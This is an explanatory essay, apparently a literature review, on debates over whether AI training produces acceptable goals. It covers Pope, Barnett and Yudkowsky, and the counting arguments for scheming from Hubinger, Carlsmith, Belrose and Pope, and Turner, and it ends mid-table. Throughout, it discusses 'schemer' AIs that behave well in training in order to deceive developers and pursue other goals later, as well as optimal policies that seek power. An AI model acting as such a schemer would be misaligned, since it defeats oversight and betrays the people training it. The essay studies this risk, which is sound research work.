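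The second step is that few learning processes produce capable minds. Researchers have tried networks that edit their own weights, networks that train other networks, simulated evolution and many other methods, and Pope says most of these don't work very well. The recipe that works is a lot of training in prediction followed by a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. Pope thinks the human brain learns in much the same way, and that evolution and engineers therefore arrived at similar solutions.

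Third, Pope argues that once developers choose a learning process and a set of data, little about the resulting mind can vary. Two technical papers support this step. Fourth, he argues that the data come mostly from human text, and mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This should make AIs even more like humans than the similarity in learning processes alone would. Pope concludes that the minds developers could build are clustered together, lie closer to humans than the sphere suggests, and differ from one another mainly because of their data.

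The first step is right about data, but by itself it gives no reason for optimism. A thin surface can miss a target, and if the target lies in a gap between the strands, no number of training runs will reach it. The second step rests on two examples, brains and neural networks, which aren't fully independent because engineers originally modelled the artificial neuron on the biological one. Two minds could also learn in the same way and want different things. The argument therefore depends mostly on the last two steps.

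### Joining networks that trained apart

The first of the two papers, *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022), is about whether separately trained networks represent things alike. Many networks consist of an *encoder*, which turns an input into a list of numbers (its *representation*), and a *decoder*, which uses those numbers to do a task. Encoders that start from different random parameters give the same input different numbers, so a decoder trained with one usually fails with another. But Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues noticed that the angles between representations stay about the same across encoders, as if someone had merely rotated the whole arrangement.

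They therefore described each input *x* by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors:

r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), sim(x, a₂), …, sim(x, a_k))

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and rotating or rescaling all the representations together doesn't change it. A decoder trained on these lists could then work with an encoder it had never trained with.

In one test, networks compressed and rebuilt images of handwritten digits. The average error was 1.18 for matched pairs, in which the encoder and decoder had trained together, and 2.83 for mismatched pairs. Without the anchors, the error for mismatched pairs was 97.79. In another test, a classifier that had learned to rate English product reviews scored 90.1 out of 100 with its own encoder, 82.8 with a Spanish one and 65.7 with a Japanese one. The hardest test used four encoders of different designs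 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Matched pairs scored between 73 and 82, and mismatched pairs between 31 and 62.

Random guessing among 1,000 categories would score close to zero, so even the worst of these pairs shared a great deal. But the scores measure how networks describe pictures and sentences, not what they do with the descriptions. A decoder that had learned to call good reviews bad and bad reviews good would work equally well with the same encoders, because only its labels would be different. Moschella and colleagues give good evidence that separate networks form similar concepts, which is all that Pope cites them for. But an AI's goal depends at least partly on how it uses its concepts. If two AIs had identical concepts of human welfare, one could use them to promote welfare and the other to exploit people.

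### Forty directions out of 28.5 million

Pope says the second paper shows that an ImageNet classifier can be trained through only 40 of its nearly 30 million parameters. The March 2021 version of *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2021) instead reports training a network with 28.5 million parameters along 40 directions to sort CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The ImageNet network used 120 directions. Each direction is also a combination of many parameters rather than a single one, so moving along it can change the whole network.

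Li and colleagues first trained the network normally for a while, saving its parameters after every pass through the data. They then calculated the 40 directions in which these snapshots differed most. Finally, they retrained the network from its original starting point, allowing its parameters to change only along those 40 directions. On CIFAR-100 it classified 70.2% of new photographs correctly, compared with 68.9% after ordinary training. The ImageNet network scored 69.7% with 120 directions and 69.8% with all its parameters.

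The figure of 40 is less remarkable than it looks beside 28.5 million, because the researchers took either 50 or 100 snapshots, and 50 points can differ from their average in at most 49 independent directions, however large the network is. More impressively, the directions were still useful beyond the part of training they came from. Ordinary training had reached only 58.4% after 50 passes, but retraining along 40 directions from those passes reached 68.7%, almost as high as 200 passes of ordinary training.

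Earlier researchers had chosen directions at random and needed many more of them. The table compares results for a small network with 78,330 parameters on CIFAR-10.

| How the directions were chosen | Number of directions | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all parameters | 78,330 | 83.8% |
| At random | 7,982 | 58.4% |
| At random, with an improved method | 7,982 | 70.3% |
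| From snapshots of ordinary training | 15 | 85.2% |

Fifteen directions are enough only if one knows which fifteen to use, and the experiment found them by first training all the parameters. It shows that one training run follows a fairly simple path, but Pope needs a claim about many runs. Each run starts from different random parameters and could have its own set of directions, so the runs could end in many different places even if every path is simple. Pope acknowledges that ordinary training is much less restrictive than the 40-direction method, but still expects the range of resulting minds to have very few dimensions compared with the full space.

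Another test in the paper supports a more modest version of the idea. Li and colleagues gave 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Ordinary training ended at 24.8% accuracy on new images because the network memorized the false labels, while training along 30 directions reached 51.0%. The main directions of training apparently capture what the examples have in common and leave out much of the noise. If human feedback contained random mistakes, a similar effect might keep them out of an AI's goal. It would not keep out a mistake that human raters made consistently, because the examples would have that mistake in common too.

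### Effective dimension

To apply Pope's argument to goals, we need the *effective dimension* of the goal prior, which is the number of independent directions in which the goals produced by training vary enough to matter. "Enough to matter" depends on how much variation people can tolerate. In the earlier example with 100 features, goals were spread evenly over each feature's range. Suppose instead that goals vary in 100 independent directions, that the ideal value in each is 0, and that people can accept anything from −1 to 1. If training produces a bell curve in each direction, with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of an acceptable value in that direction is

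Φ((1 − μ)/σ) − Φ((−1 − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The chance of an acceptable goal is the product of all 100 such numbers.

| Spread of the goals | Centre | Chance of an acceptable goal |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 10 in all 100 directions | 0 everywhere | about 10^−110 |
| σ = 0.1 in 95 directions, 10 in five | 0 everywhere | about 3 in a million |
| The same | 3 in one wide direction | about 3 in a million |
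| The same | 3 in one narrow direction | about 10^−94 |

In the first row, each of the 100 directions has about an 8% chance of an acceptable value, and training succeeds only if all of them get one. In the second row, the 95 narrow directions almost always get acceptable values, so the effective dimension is five. This improves the odds by more than a hundred orders of magnitude, but training still nearly always fails. For an even chance of success, the standard deviation in the other five directions would have to fall from 10 to about 0.66.

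The bottom two rows show what happens when training is slightly off target. Moving the centre of a wide direction from 0 to 3 makes hardly any difference, because most of its values were unacceptable anyway. Moving the centre of a narrow direction to 3 makes success practically impossible, because the nearest acceptable value is at least 20 standard deviations away. Even moving a narrow direction's centre from 0.7 to 1.3 cuts the chance that the direction is acceptable from 99.9% to 0.1%, although the effective dimension is five in both cases.

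Low dimension therefore helps only if the distribution is centred in the right place, and it makes a wrong centre harder to notice. Pope suggests in a footnote that a training method that works 99% of the time could become nearly perfect if developers trained several models and had them check one another. This would catch errors that differ from run to run. If every run misses by the same amount in the same direction, the models will agree with each other and all be wrong. But if developers discovered such an error some other way, they would know it affected every run and could correct the training method once instead of inspecting each model.

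The number of directions that matter also depends on how much variation people can tolerate. If people could accept only values between −0.05 and 0.05, all 100 directions would matter, and the chance of getting the 95 narrow ones right would fall from nearly 1 to roughly 10^−40. To tell which case applies, one would need to know what people can tolerate as well as the spread of trained models. Neither of Pope's two papers measures the spread of goals, so the numbers in the table are only illustrations.

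### What decides where the centre is

Pope argues that the centre of the range of goals depends on the training data. He observes that developers can instil a behaviour in a model roughly to the extent that they have examples of it. On the podcast, Yudkowsky had proposed the test task of making a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. Pope replies that nobody has ever been seen doing this, whereas the training data contain countless examples of people acting on human values, giving help and supervising AIs. A training method that works much better for human-like goals than for copying strawberries would be unlikely to produce arbitrary goals and well suited to producing the ones people want.

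This part of the reply matters most because it concerns which goals are likely, not just how many there are. Its weakness is that human text also contains a lot of fraud, cruelty and flattery. Post-training has to select among the characters a base model can imitate, and it selects by behaviour. By 2026 developers were also using verifiable rewards, so part of the training signal no longer came from human examples.

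Predicting what people do is also different from wanting what they want. Yudkowsky guessed on the podcast that a system trained to predict humans might come to like tiny human-like things that are easier to predict. Pope answers that predicting text is what these models do, not what they want. People's brains constantly predict what they are about to see, yet few people sit in a dark room to make those predictions come true. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's guess, but if heavy training in prediction doesn't create a desire to predict, we can't just assume that predicting kind people creates a desire to be kind.

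The two sides disagree about evolution for similar reasons. Evolution rewarded people for eating sugar and fat, and they now love ice cream, which did not exist when those tastes evolved. Pope says this is not mysterious, because people come to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. On this view, developers should avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. In the comments, one reader raised the problem from the barn example, that two goals can agree on every training example, yet only one of them may lead to ice cream. The reader also described aligned AI as a narrow target that most combinations of a loss function and a training set would miss.

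That last remark applies the small-target argument to training recipes instead of goals. Developers don't choose recipes at random either, but by how models behave in tests, so the remark is a serious problem for Pope only if bad recipes often pass those tests. The ice cream objection gives a reason to think they might.

### Understanding values without having them

Later in 2023, the debate focused on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March and which could answer many moral questions sensibly. The main reply to optimists was that a model can understand human values without being motivated by them, just as a swindler can understand what a victim wants. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, agreed with this distinction but thought it was incomplete.

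Barnett separates understanding human values from *specifying* them. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. People who have specified their values have a function they can use to find out how good or bad any outcome is. Barnett argues that GPT-4 was close to providing such a function, about as reliably as an ordinary person, and that researchers at MIRI had expected this to be hard. One of his examples is a 2017 talk in which Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods a room because its instructions were only to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what its users meant. Barnett claims only that one of two hard problems had turned out easier than MIRI said, not that GPT-4 cared about human values.

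Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human values mattered because it made the already difficult job of getting something into an AI's preferences harder. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the finished machine but whose absence is not what prevents anyone from building it. His account fits his 2001 example of an AI that learns about punching from the internet, but it fits Barnett's quotations less well, since Soares's broom fails by pursuing a goal that leaves out things Mickey cares about.

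One commenter summarized the disagreement in terms of information, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. It said that Yudkowsky thinks human values take so many bits to describe that nobody will get them into an AI by chance, while Barnett thinks a very short message, "call GPT and ask it what's good", now refers to all those bits. Somebody objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short. Others thought this unfair to language models, which could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning, unlike a stranger on the phone. A short reference does make the target easier to describe, but an AI must still adopt it as a goal.

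### Easier to point to, but easier than what?

Another commenter argued that the length of the message matters less than how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose that an AI already has a detailed model of the world, that its goal is a pointer to something in that model, and that each extra bit in the pointer halves a goal's probability. If it takes 20 bits to point to human values and 15 bits to point to "whatever the raters approve of", the second goal is 2^5, or 32, times as likely. A better world model might shorten both pointers by 10 bits, to 10 and 5, but the second goal would still be 32 times as likely.

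So language models can make human values much easier to point to without making them any more likely than rival goals. The commenter suspected that one rival, accurate prediction, had become particularly easy to point to. These bit counts are invented, and nobody in the thread could measure real ones, but they show that comparing acceptable goals with the other goals that perform as well in training would settle the matter.

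A commenter on the pessimistic side said that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make mistakes in economics too, and training will correct them. But an AI that cares little for human welfare can be excellent at both. An opponent replied that developers control the loss function, so they can penalize wrong preferences by including many examples that test them. For instance, a model that learned never to lie would lose points when it told the truth to Nazis, and would learn the exception.

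The pessimist's answer was another version of the barn problem. If developers want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi will score exactly as well as one that wants diamond, as long as it believes that producing diamond is currently the best way to be allowed to calculate them. The opponent's case is therefore reasonable for ordinary situations, where people can recognize and penalize bad behaviour, but weaker for situations that never come up in training.

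### Is there a difference to find?

Some readers doubted that the distinction between predicting human preferences and sharing them was clear enough to support so much of the argument. One asked what anyone knew about the inside of GPT-4 that justified saying it predicted human preferences but did not share them. Another pointed out that children learn morals partly by predicting how people will react to their behavior and letting those predictions guide their choices. If human values form this way, a good predictive model of human approval might be a large step toward having those values.

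A commenter on the pessimistic side imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate the physics of the universe and predict text from the result. It would answer moral questions much as people do, because it would in effect be simulating people. But it would represent only particles, with no concept of human values that a goal could refer to. Sensible answers therefore don't prove that a model has a usable concept of human values, let alone that the concept guides its actions.

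Real networks don't have enough computing power to predict text this way, so they have to use descriptions that take less computation. The results of Moschella and colleagues suggest that different networks settle on similar descriptions. The commenter accepted that evidence about a model's internals would be relevant in a way that its answers are not, and mentioned research in which changing the inside of a maze-solving network changed where it went. But the commenter still gave such evidence little weight, because more capable AIs may work very differently.

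A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, takes a middle position. It accepts that an AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but argues that the concept is more likely to shape what the AI wants if the AI learns it early, as language models do, before anyone rewards them for being honest. Pope notes that evolution could not have made early humans value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. But language models also learn what raters like to hear, so rewarding honest-sounding answers favours honesty over pleasing the raters only when the raters can tell the two apart.

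## 2022 to 2024: counting arguments for scheming and the comparison with overfitting

Training cannot favour honesty over pleasing the raters if the raters can't tell the two apart. *Scheming* is an extreme case of this problem. A schemer behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later, so its good behaviour is no evidence of a good goal. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers debated whether they could predict scheming with a *counting argument*, an inference that X is more likely than Y because there are more possible Xs. Here the premise is that many more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well sincerely. If the argument works, it supports premise 3 of the small-target argument, because it explains how training could reward good behaviour without giving an AI goals that fall within the target.

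### Christ, Luther and Pascal

In an influential talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that scheming is the default outcome of machine learning. He assumes a training process so varied and demanding that an AI can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of AI would then behave perfectly, and Hubinger describes them with an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris.

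Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to require. Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is a good bet, follows it to stay out of hell, though he would rather do something else. An AI like Christ has the intended goal built in, an AI like Luther has the goal of doing whatever its developers want, and an AI like Pascal is a schemer.

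All three behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on its inductive biases. Hubinger makes a first estimate of what those biases favour by counting the possible versions of each. There is only one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, because they can use different copies of the Bible or understand it in different but equivalent ways. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can want anything in the long term as long as he expects punishment for disobedience.

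Hubinger connects this count to simplicity. Suppose an AI's design is a string of 100 bits and every string is equally likely. If one kind of AI needs 60 particular bits, the other 40 can be anything, which leaves 2^40 possible strings. A kind that needs only 20 particular bits has 2^80, about a trillion times as many. A Christ needs the developers' whole goal written into its design, while a Pascal needs only some simple long-term goal, such as "gold coins", and can work out the rest when it runs. The more complicated the developers' goal is, the more Pascals there are for each Christ.

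This assumes that the three kinds of AI differ only in their goals. If a Pascal's goal were 20 bits shorter than a Christ's, but the Pascal also needed 30 bits of machinery for deciding when to behave and when to defect, Pascals would be about a thousand times rarer than Christs. Hubinger argues that making these decisions requires extra computation, not extra parameters, and grants that schemers are at a disadvantage if training favours fast designs.

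### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI trained with pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback on long, realistic tasks. He assumed the AI would be somewhat more capable than humans, pursue goals coherently and understand its own situation.

Carlsmith compares four kinds of AI that could score well in training. If developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each training episode, a "training saint" wants those coins. A second kind of AI wants something that nearly always comes with the coins, and a third wants the reward itself. The fourth, a schemer, can want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as scheming is a good way to get them. An AI that isn't a schemer can still be unsafe, since developers may have rewarded the wrong thing.

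According to the *strict counting argument*, these numbers alone mean that training will probably select a schemer, unless there is some further reason to think otherwise. Carlsmith does not endorse it, because it treats every individual model as equally likely, although gradient descent may favour one kind over another. In his example, Bob lives in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but he may well eat Mexican food if he prefers it.

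Carlsmith also considers a case with 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the options, 100 steps are enough to overcome these odds, and by his understanding a very large training run may take more than a million. But the steps will only push against schemers if schemers score worse than other AIs. He hopes they will score slightly worse, because working out how and when to deceive people takes effort that other AIs can spend on the task. Developers could increase this disadvantage by giving AIs less time to think.

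The version that persuades Carlsmith is the *hazy counting argument*. It says that there seem to be "lots of ways" for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training won't select a schemer. The number of goals that would lead to a behaviour still matters in this version. For example, Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that an AI behaves well to get its developers a pay rise, because so few goals would lead to that. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and worries that scheming seems plausible to him partly because people around him take it seriously.

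### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that both versions depend on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no other evidence. They argue that the principle works for coins and dice because people make them to behave that way. Even for a die, it fails if we apply it to orientations in space instead of faces. If every orientation were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner or an edge.

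The probability of scheming also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the two options are "schemer" and "not a schemer", the principle gives scheming a probability of 50%. With Carlsmith's four kinds of AI it gives 25%, which matches his estimate, although he didn't derive it this way. If each goal counts as a separate option and there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, scheming is practically certain. The same difficulty appears in Bertrand's paradox, in which three natural ways of drawing a random line across a circle give three different probabilities that the line exceeds a certain length. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, uses the paradox to argue against confident predictions, but still treats counts as some evidence, which gets weaker the less they resemble real training.

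Carlsmith answered that people can't easily do without something like the principle of indifference. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems right to give each resident a probability of about one in a thousand, even though no die roll chose the murderer. He asked what Belrose and Pope would use instead of the principle. That is a fair question, but the principle is easier to apply to the town than to goals, because we have no standard way to divide goal space into goals, as we do for dividing a town into residents.

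### A count that predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope's main argument is a parody that applies the strict argument to overfitting. A network *overfits* if it learns its training examples in a way that fails on new ones. A network has to learn a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, but an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so the strict argument implies that training should produce one.

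Their example is an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. The researchers trained the network on 992 of the problems. Any function that gets those right can give any answer to the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

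19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

A typical one of these functions gets only about 5,000 of the other problems right, or 0.005%. Belrose and Pope report that the share that gets more than half of them right is too small for standard software to compute. A calculation using logarithms puts it at about 1 in 10^(185 million). Yet trained networks do generalize to new addition problems.

The count also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions and most of those functions are bad. Belrose and Pope say that in practice wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, as long as engineers adjust the starting parameters and the size of the training steps to the width.

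Zhang and colleagues showed with random labels that networks can memorize, and solutions that generalize badly may even be close to ones that generalize well. In an experiment with two possible labels, Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right. These networks were close in parameter space to an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% right.

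The parody has the same form as the strict argument and a true premise, but its conclusion is false, so the strict argument fails as a general rule for neural networks. Belrose and Pope apply the parody to the hazy argument too. They say that there are also "lots of ways" to overfit, and that researchers who gave substantial weight to overfitting turned out to be wrong. They add that deep learning must be strongly biased toward generalizing as people want, because otherwise it "wouldn't be economically useful".

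Scheming is harder to detect than overfitting, which weakens the comparison. An overfitting network fails on new problems, so researchers can test for overfitting. A schemer would pass that test, because it has every reason to answer correctly, and it would be economically useful until it stopped cooperating. The success of deep learning is therefore excellent evidence that networks learn patterns that hold beyond the training examples, but much weaker evidence about why a network behaves well.

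### Was overfitting a reasonable prediction?

In a reply, Carlsmith accepted that his way of reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had trained a network. He didn't think this was a mistake, because someone who knew about the problems with the principle of indifference but nothing about machine learning should not have been very surprised if networks had overfitted.

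Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob to explain why one failed prediction need not discredit the method. Bob now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and he ate out on Saturday. The week before, he had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting venues would have favoured the cinema, but Carlsmith still thinks there is a substantial probability that Bob chose a Chinese restaurant on Saturday.

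How much the golf should change our minds depends on what else we thought possible. Suppose we start with two equally likely theories, that Bob picks a venue at random or that he picks a type of venue at random. A Chinese restaurant has a probability of 91% under the first theory and 33% under the second, so its overall probability starts at 62%. Golf had a probability of 9% under the first theory and 33% under the second, so after the golf we should lower the probability of the first theory from 50% to 21%. The probability of a Chinese restaurant then falls to 46%, which is still substantial.

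Neural networks provide much stronger evidence than one game of golf. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the training data, the chance of succeeding at addition would be about 1 in 10^(185 million), so we can reject that theory. The remaining theory is that training picks between kinds of network, and the probability of scheming then depends on how many kinds we distinguish. Carlsmith is right that the failure of the overfitting prediction doesn't make scheming very unlikely. But the "substantial weight" he gives to scheming now depends on an arbitrary list of kinds rather than on the number of goals.

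One reader objected that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers spent years learning how to train them, and that nobody has yet learned how to prevent scheming. Researchers did have to learn how to build good networks, but Zhang and colleagues' networks generalized nearly as well without two standard techniques against overfitting, so those techniques are not the main reason the networks generalize.

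Carlsmith also asked what we can infer about networks' biases from their success. That success is evidence against scheming only if it shows that training favours some property schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, since a bias toward simple functions would explain why networks generalize. But proponents say schemers can have simpler goals than other AIs, so this bias could make scheming more likely.

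### What Hubinger says he was counting

Hubinger agreed that counting functions is never a sound way to predict what training will find, but denied having done so. Hubinger said the talk's arguments had always been about parameters or the length of descriptions, and counts of that kind do not predict overfitting.

Hubinger illustrated this with a program that has to fit some points lying on a line. Only one function continues the line, but many different programs produce it. A program that memorizes the points can do anything elsewhere. If programs are 100 bits long and producing the line takes 20, the other 80 do nothing, so 2^80 programs produce it. If memorizing the points takes 60 bits, the other 40 determine what the program does elsewhere, so 2^40 programs memorize the points. A program chosen at random is therefore about a trillion times more likely to produce the line than to memorize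 the points, even though there are up to 2^40 memorizing functions and only one line.

In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, a commenter applied this reasoning to goals. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and if a design contains only the shorter string, whatever random bits come next will serve as the goal. So a count of programs can predict both that networks generalize and that their goals are arbitrary. This is the best available way to fix the counting argument, but it assumes that the AI can already plan and deceive. The commenter accepted that most designs can't, but argued that people who ask about a very capable AI have already assumed those abilities. But training might produce these abilities in a form that makes some goals much more likely than others.

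Another reader called the comparison with overfitting a straw man because well-known proponents of counting arguments talk about "bits" and "complexity" rather than functions. A commenter on Alex Turner's related essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, made a similar complaint but acknowledged that proponents might have been counting functions in practice and reinterpreted their arguments afterwards.

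Belrose and Pope's side gave three replies. First, Hubinger himself calls the passage about Christ, Luther and Pascal a counting argument in the talk. Second, the greater number of Pascals would hardly matter unless each individual had a roughly similar probability. Third, the claim that there is only one Christ makes no sense for parameters, because rearranging a network's neurons gives a great many equivalent networks. Hubinger answered that the talk was meant to explain the idea at a very high level.

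Second, they thought they had attacked the strongest version of the argument, the one that counts functions. That version at least makes it clear why there would be more schemers than saints. But the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than saints is a factual one, and it could easily be false.

Third, they doubted that anyone could learn much about gradient descent by counting bit strings. Such counts come from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no physical computer can carry out. Mathematicians have a good description of the prior for very wide networks, so Belrose and Pope's side challenged Hubinger to base a count on that. Hubinger said this was exactly the right sort of count, but that it is very hard to connect such low-level properties to deception.

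The complaint that the critics attacked a straw man is partly justified. Counting programs avoids the overfitting parody, and Hubinger did mention bits in the 2022 talk. But in the question session afterwards, Hubinger said that "model space" could mean either the space of weights or the space of functions, so the critics' reading was natural. More importantly, nobody in the exchange produced a count of parameters that favoured schemers.

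One defender did suggest how such a count might begin. A capable network makes many predictions about the long-term future but needs only one good representation of what earns reward, so something picked at random from inside the network is more likely to track a long-term outcome than reward. Applied to goals, this argument still assumes that training picks one of the network's internal predictions at random and makes it the goal.

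### Does an AI have a separate goal?

Belrose and Pope also question whether there are goals to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed saving the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, and not vice versa, we could spread our probabilities evenly over goals but not over behaviours. We could then keep the counting argument for scheming while rejecting the one for overfitting.

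They call the view that goals are fundamental in this way *goal realism*. In the simplest version of this view, an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that talking about goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, training gives an AI many habits that different situations trigger, and people may find it useful to summarize those habits as a goal.

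Some of their reasons come from engineering. Training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts. Belrose and Pope also quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully general engine is inefficient because it has to store information useful only for goals it doesn't have.

Even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in any broad sense. In Belrose and Pope's example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation. A second program scores each plan by how likely it is to lead to a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It would not hack its own server or blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in records of past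 lawsuits would lead to especially low scores for such plans. The example is good evidence that strong optimization need not lead to scheming. It is weaker reassurance about the size of the target, because never operating is also an unacceptable result.

Their last reason responds to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, because snapping at either catches the same food. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no further fact about what the frog "really" aims at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they were likely to meet. They say the same is true of training, and that an AI that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters in practice.

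The barn-painting AI raises the same puzzle as the frog, and this answer works only while the situations stay similar. If somebody fills the pond with black plastic beads, the frogs' behaviour matters a great deal, because they may or may not snap at the beads. Belrose and Pope hold that goals differ only if behaviour differs in some possible situation. Two AIs that behave identically in training could still behave differently once they had the power to take over. Goal reductionism replaces the question "which goal does it have?" with "what will it do in new situations?", and Belrose and Pope acknowledge that major parts of the second question are open.

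Carlsmith objected that goals sometimes do explain behaviour straightforwardly. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the ticket will get him there. An AI that planned like this would have goals in a substantial sense, regardless of how its network stored them. Belrose and Pope's side replied that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will have goals. They described goal reductionism as a fallback argument for readers who still accepted some form of the principle of indifference, and said anyone who rejects the principle can ignore it.

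### Turner's version

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, quotes a draft of Belrose and Pope's post at length and agrees that counting functions provides practically no evidence. Turner argues that both the overfitting argument and the scheming argument rely on counting the wrong things. A better argument would compare how much of parameter space leads to scheming with how much does not, which would require knowing how many ways a network can implement each function.

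This fits the volume hypothesis, but nobody can yet calculate the volume of schemers. Turner thinks anyone who could would probably also be able to make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalize. A commenter recommended singular learning theory, a mathematical approach that researchers use to measure how much room there is around a trained network. Turner was interested but doubted that the existing work directly answered the question for deep learning. Measuring that room also would not show which networks are schemers.

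Turner is equally critical of the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy tends to be one that gains power over the environment. For example, suppose an agent can go through a left-hand door, which leads to only one outcome, or a right-hand door, which lets it choose among three. If each of the four outcomes gets a random reward from the same distribution, the best one is behind the right-hand door three times out of four. With 99 outcomes behind that door, the figure is 99%. For most goals, an agent therefore does best by keeping its options open.

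The mathematics of the power-seeking theorems is sound, but they count reward functions and assume an agent that acts optimally. Training does not draw reward functions at random, and a trained network need not act optimally for any of them. In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers on them, and he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the theorems. He is right that they are irrelevant to predicting what training will produce. They are more useful to someone who already has evidence that an AI pursues some far-reaching goal and wants to know whether power would help it achieve that goal.

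### How likely is scheming without the count?

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't justify such a low figure, because the probability then depends on the other evidence. A commenter on Turner's essay asked why Turner's starting probability was so low. Another agreed that scheming was improbable under the training Turner had in mind, but put the probability closer to 5%. A third had never relied on the counting argument, so dropping it changed almost nothing for them. Their concern came mostly from a vague intuition that scheming would serve a large class of goals.

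Belrose and Pope support their low figure with brief evidence about inductive biases. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what training favours, but networks can depart from these tendencies. Language models can carry out long chains of reasoning in writing, and adding the word "not" to a request can completely change their response.

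The case for scheming doesn't depend on counting alone either. Carlsmith pointed out that two of the arguments in *Scheming AIs* concern the path training takes. In one, an AI happens to acquire a long-term proxy goal early on, then comes to understand its training and behaves well to protect that goal. In the other, turning an AI into a schemer is the easiest way for gradient descent to raise its score. Both arguments are stronger if many goals lead to scheming, but neither needs every goal to be equally likely. Their weakness is that each small step toward scheming would have to improve the score, and nobody has shown that such a series of steps exists.

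There is some evidence that training can correct simple proxy goals. In an experiment that both sides cite, an agent learned to run to the right in a video game instead of looking for a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's post, placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The agent learned to look for the coin, even though many strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes. But it was far too simple to understand its training, so it could not have schemed.

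Turner limits the optimistic conclusion to pretraining followed by light reinforcement learning from human feedback. A commenter described a different method, in which developers let an AI reason privately at length and train it on the outcomes of its actions for a very long time, until it learns to pursue goals in many kinds of situations. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency. Reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable rewards has since become a standard part of post-training, so Turner's conclusion covers less of what developers do now than it did in 2024.

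## 2024 to 2026: whether the objections to counting also defeat the small-target argument

Belrose and Pope objected to the counting argument for scheming. Gyges endorses their post and makes a similar criticism of the small-target argument. But the two arguments start from different sets of goals, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the other.

| Step | Counting argument for scheming | Small-target argument |
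|---|---|---|
| Goals under comparison | Goals that would score well in training | All goals an AI could have |
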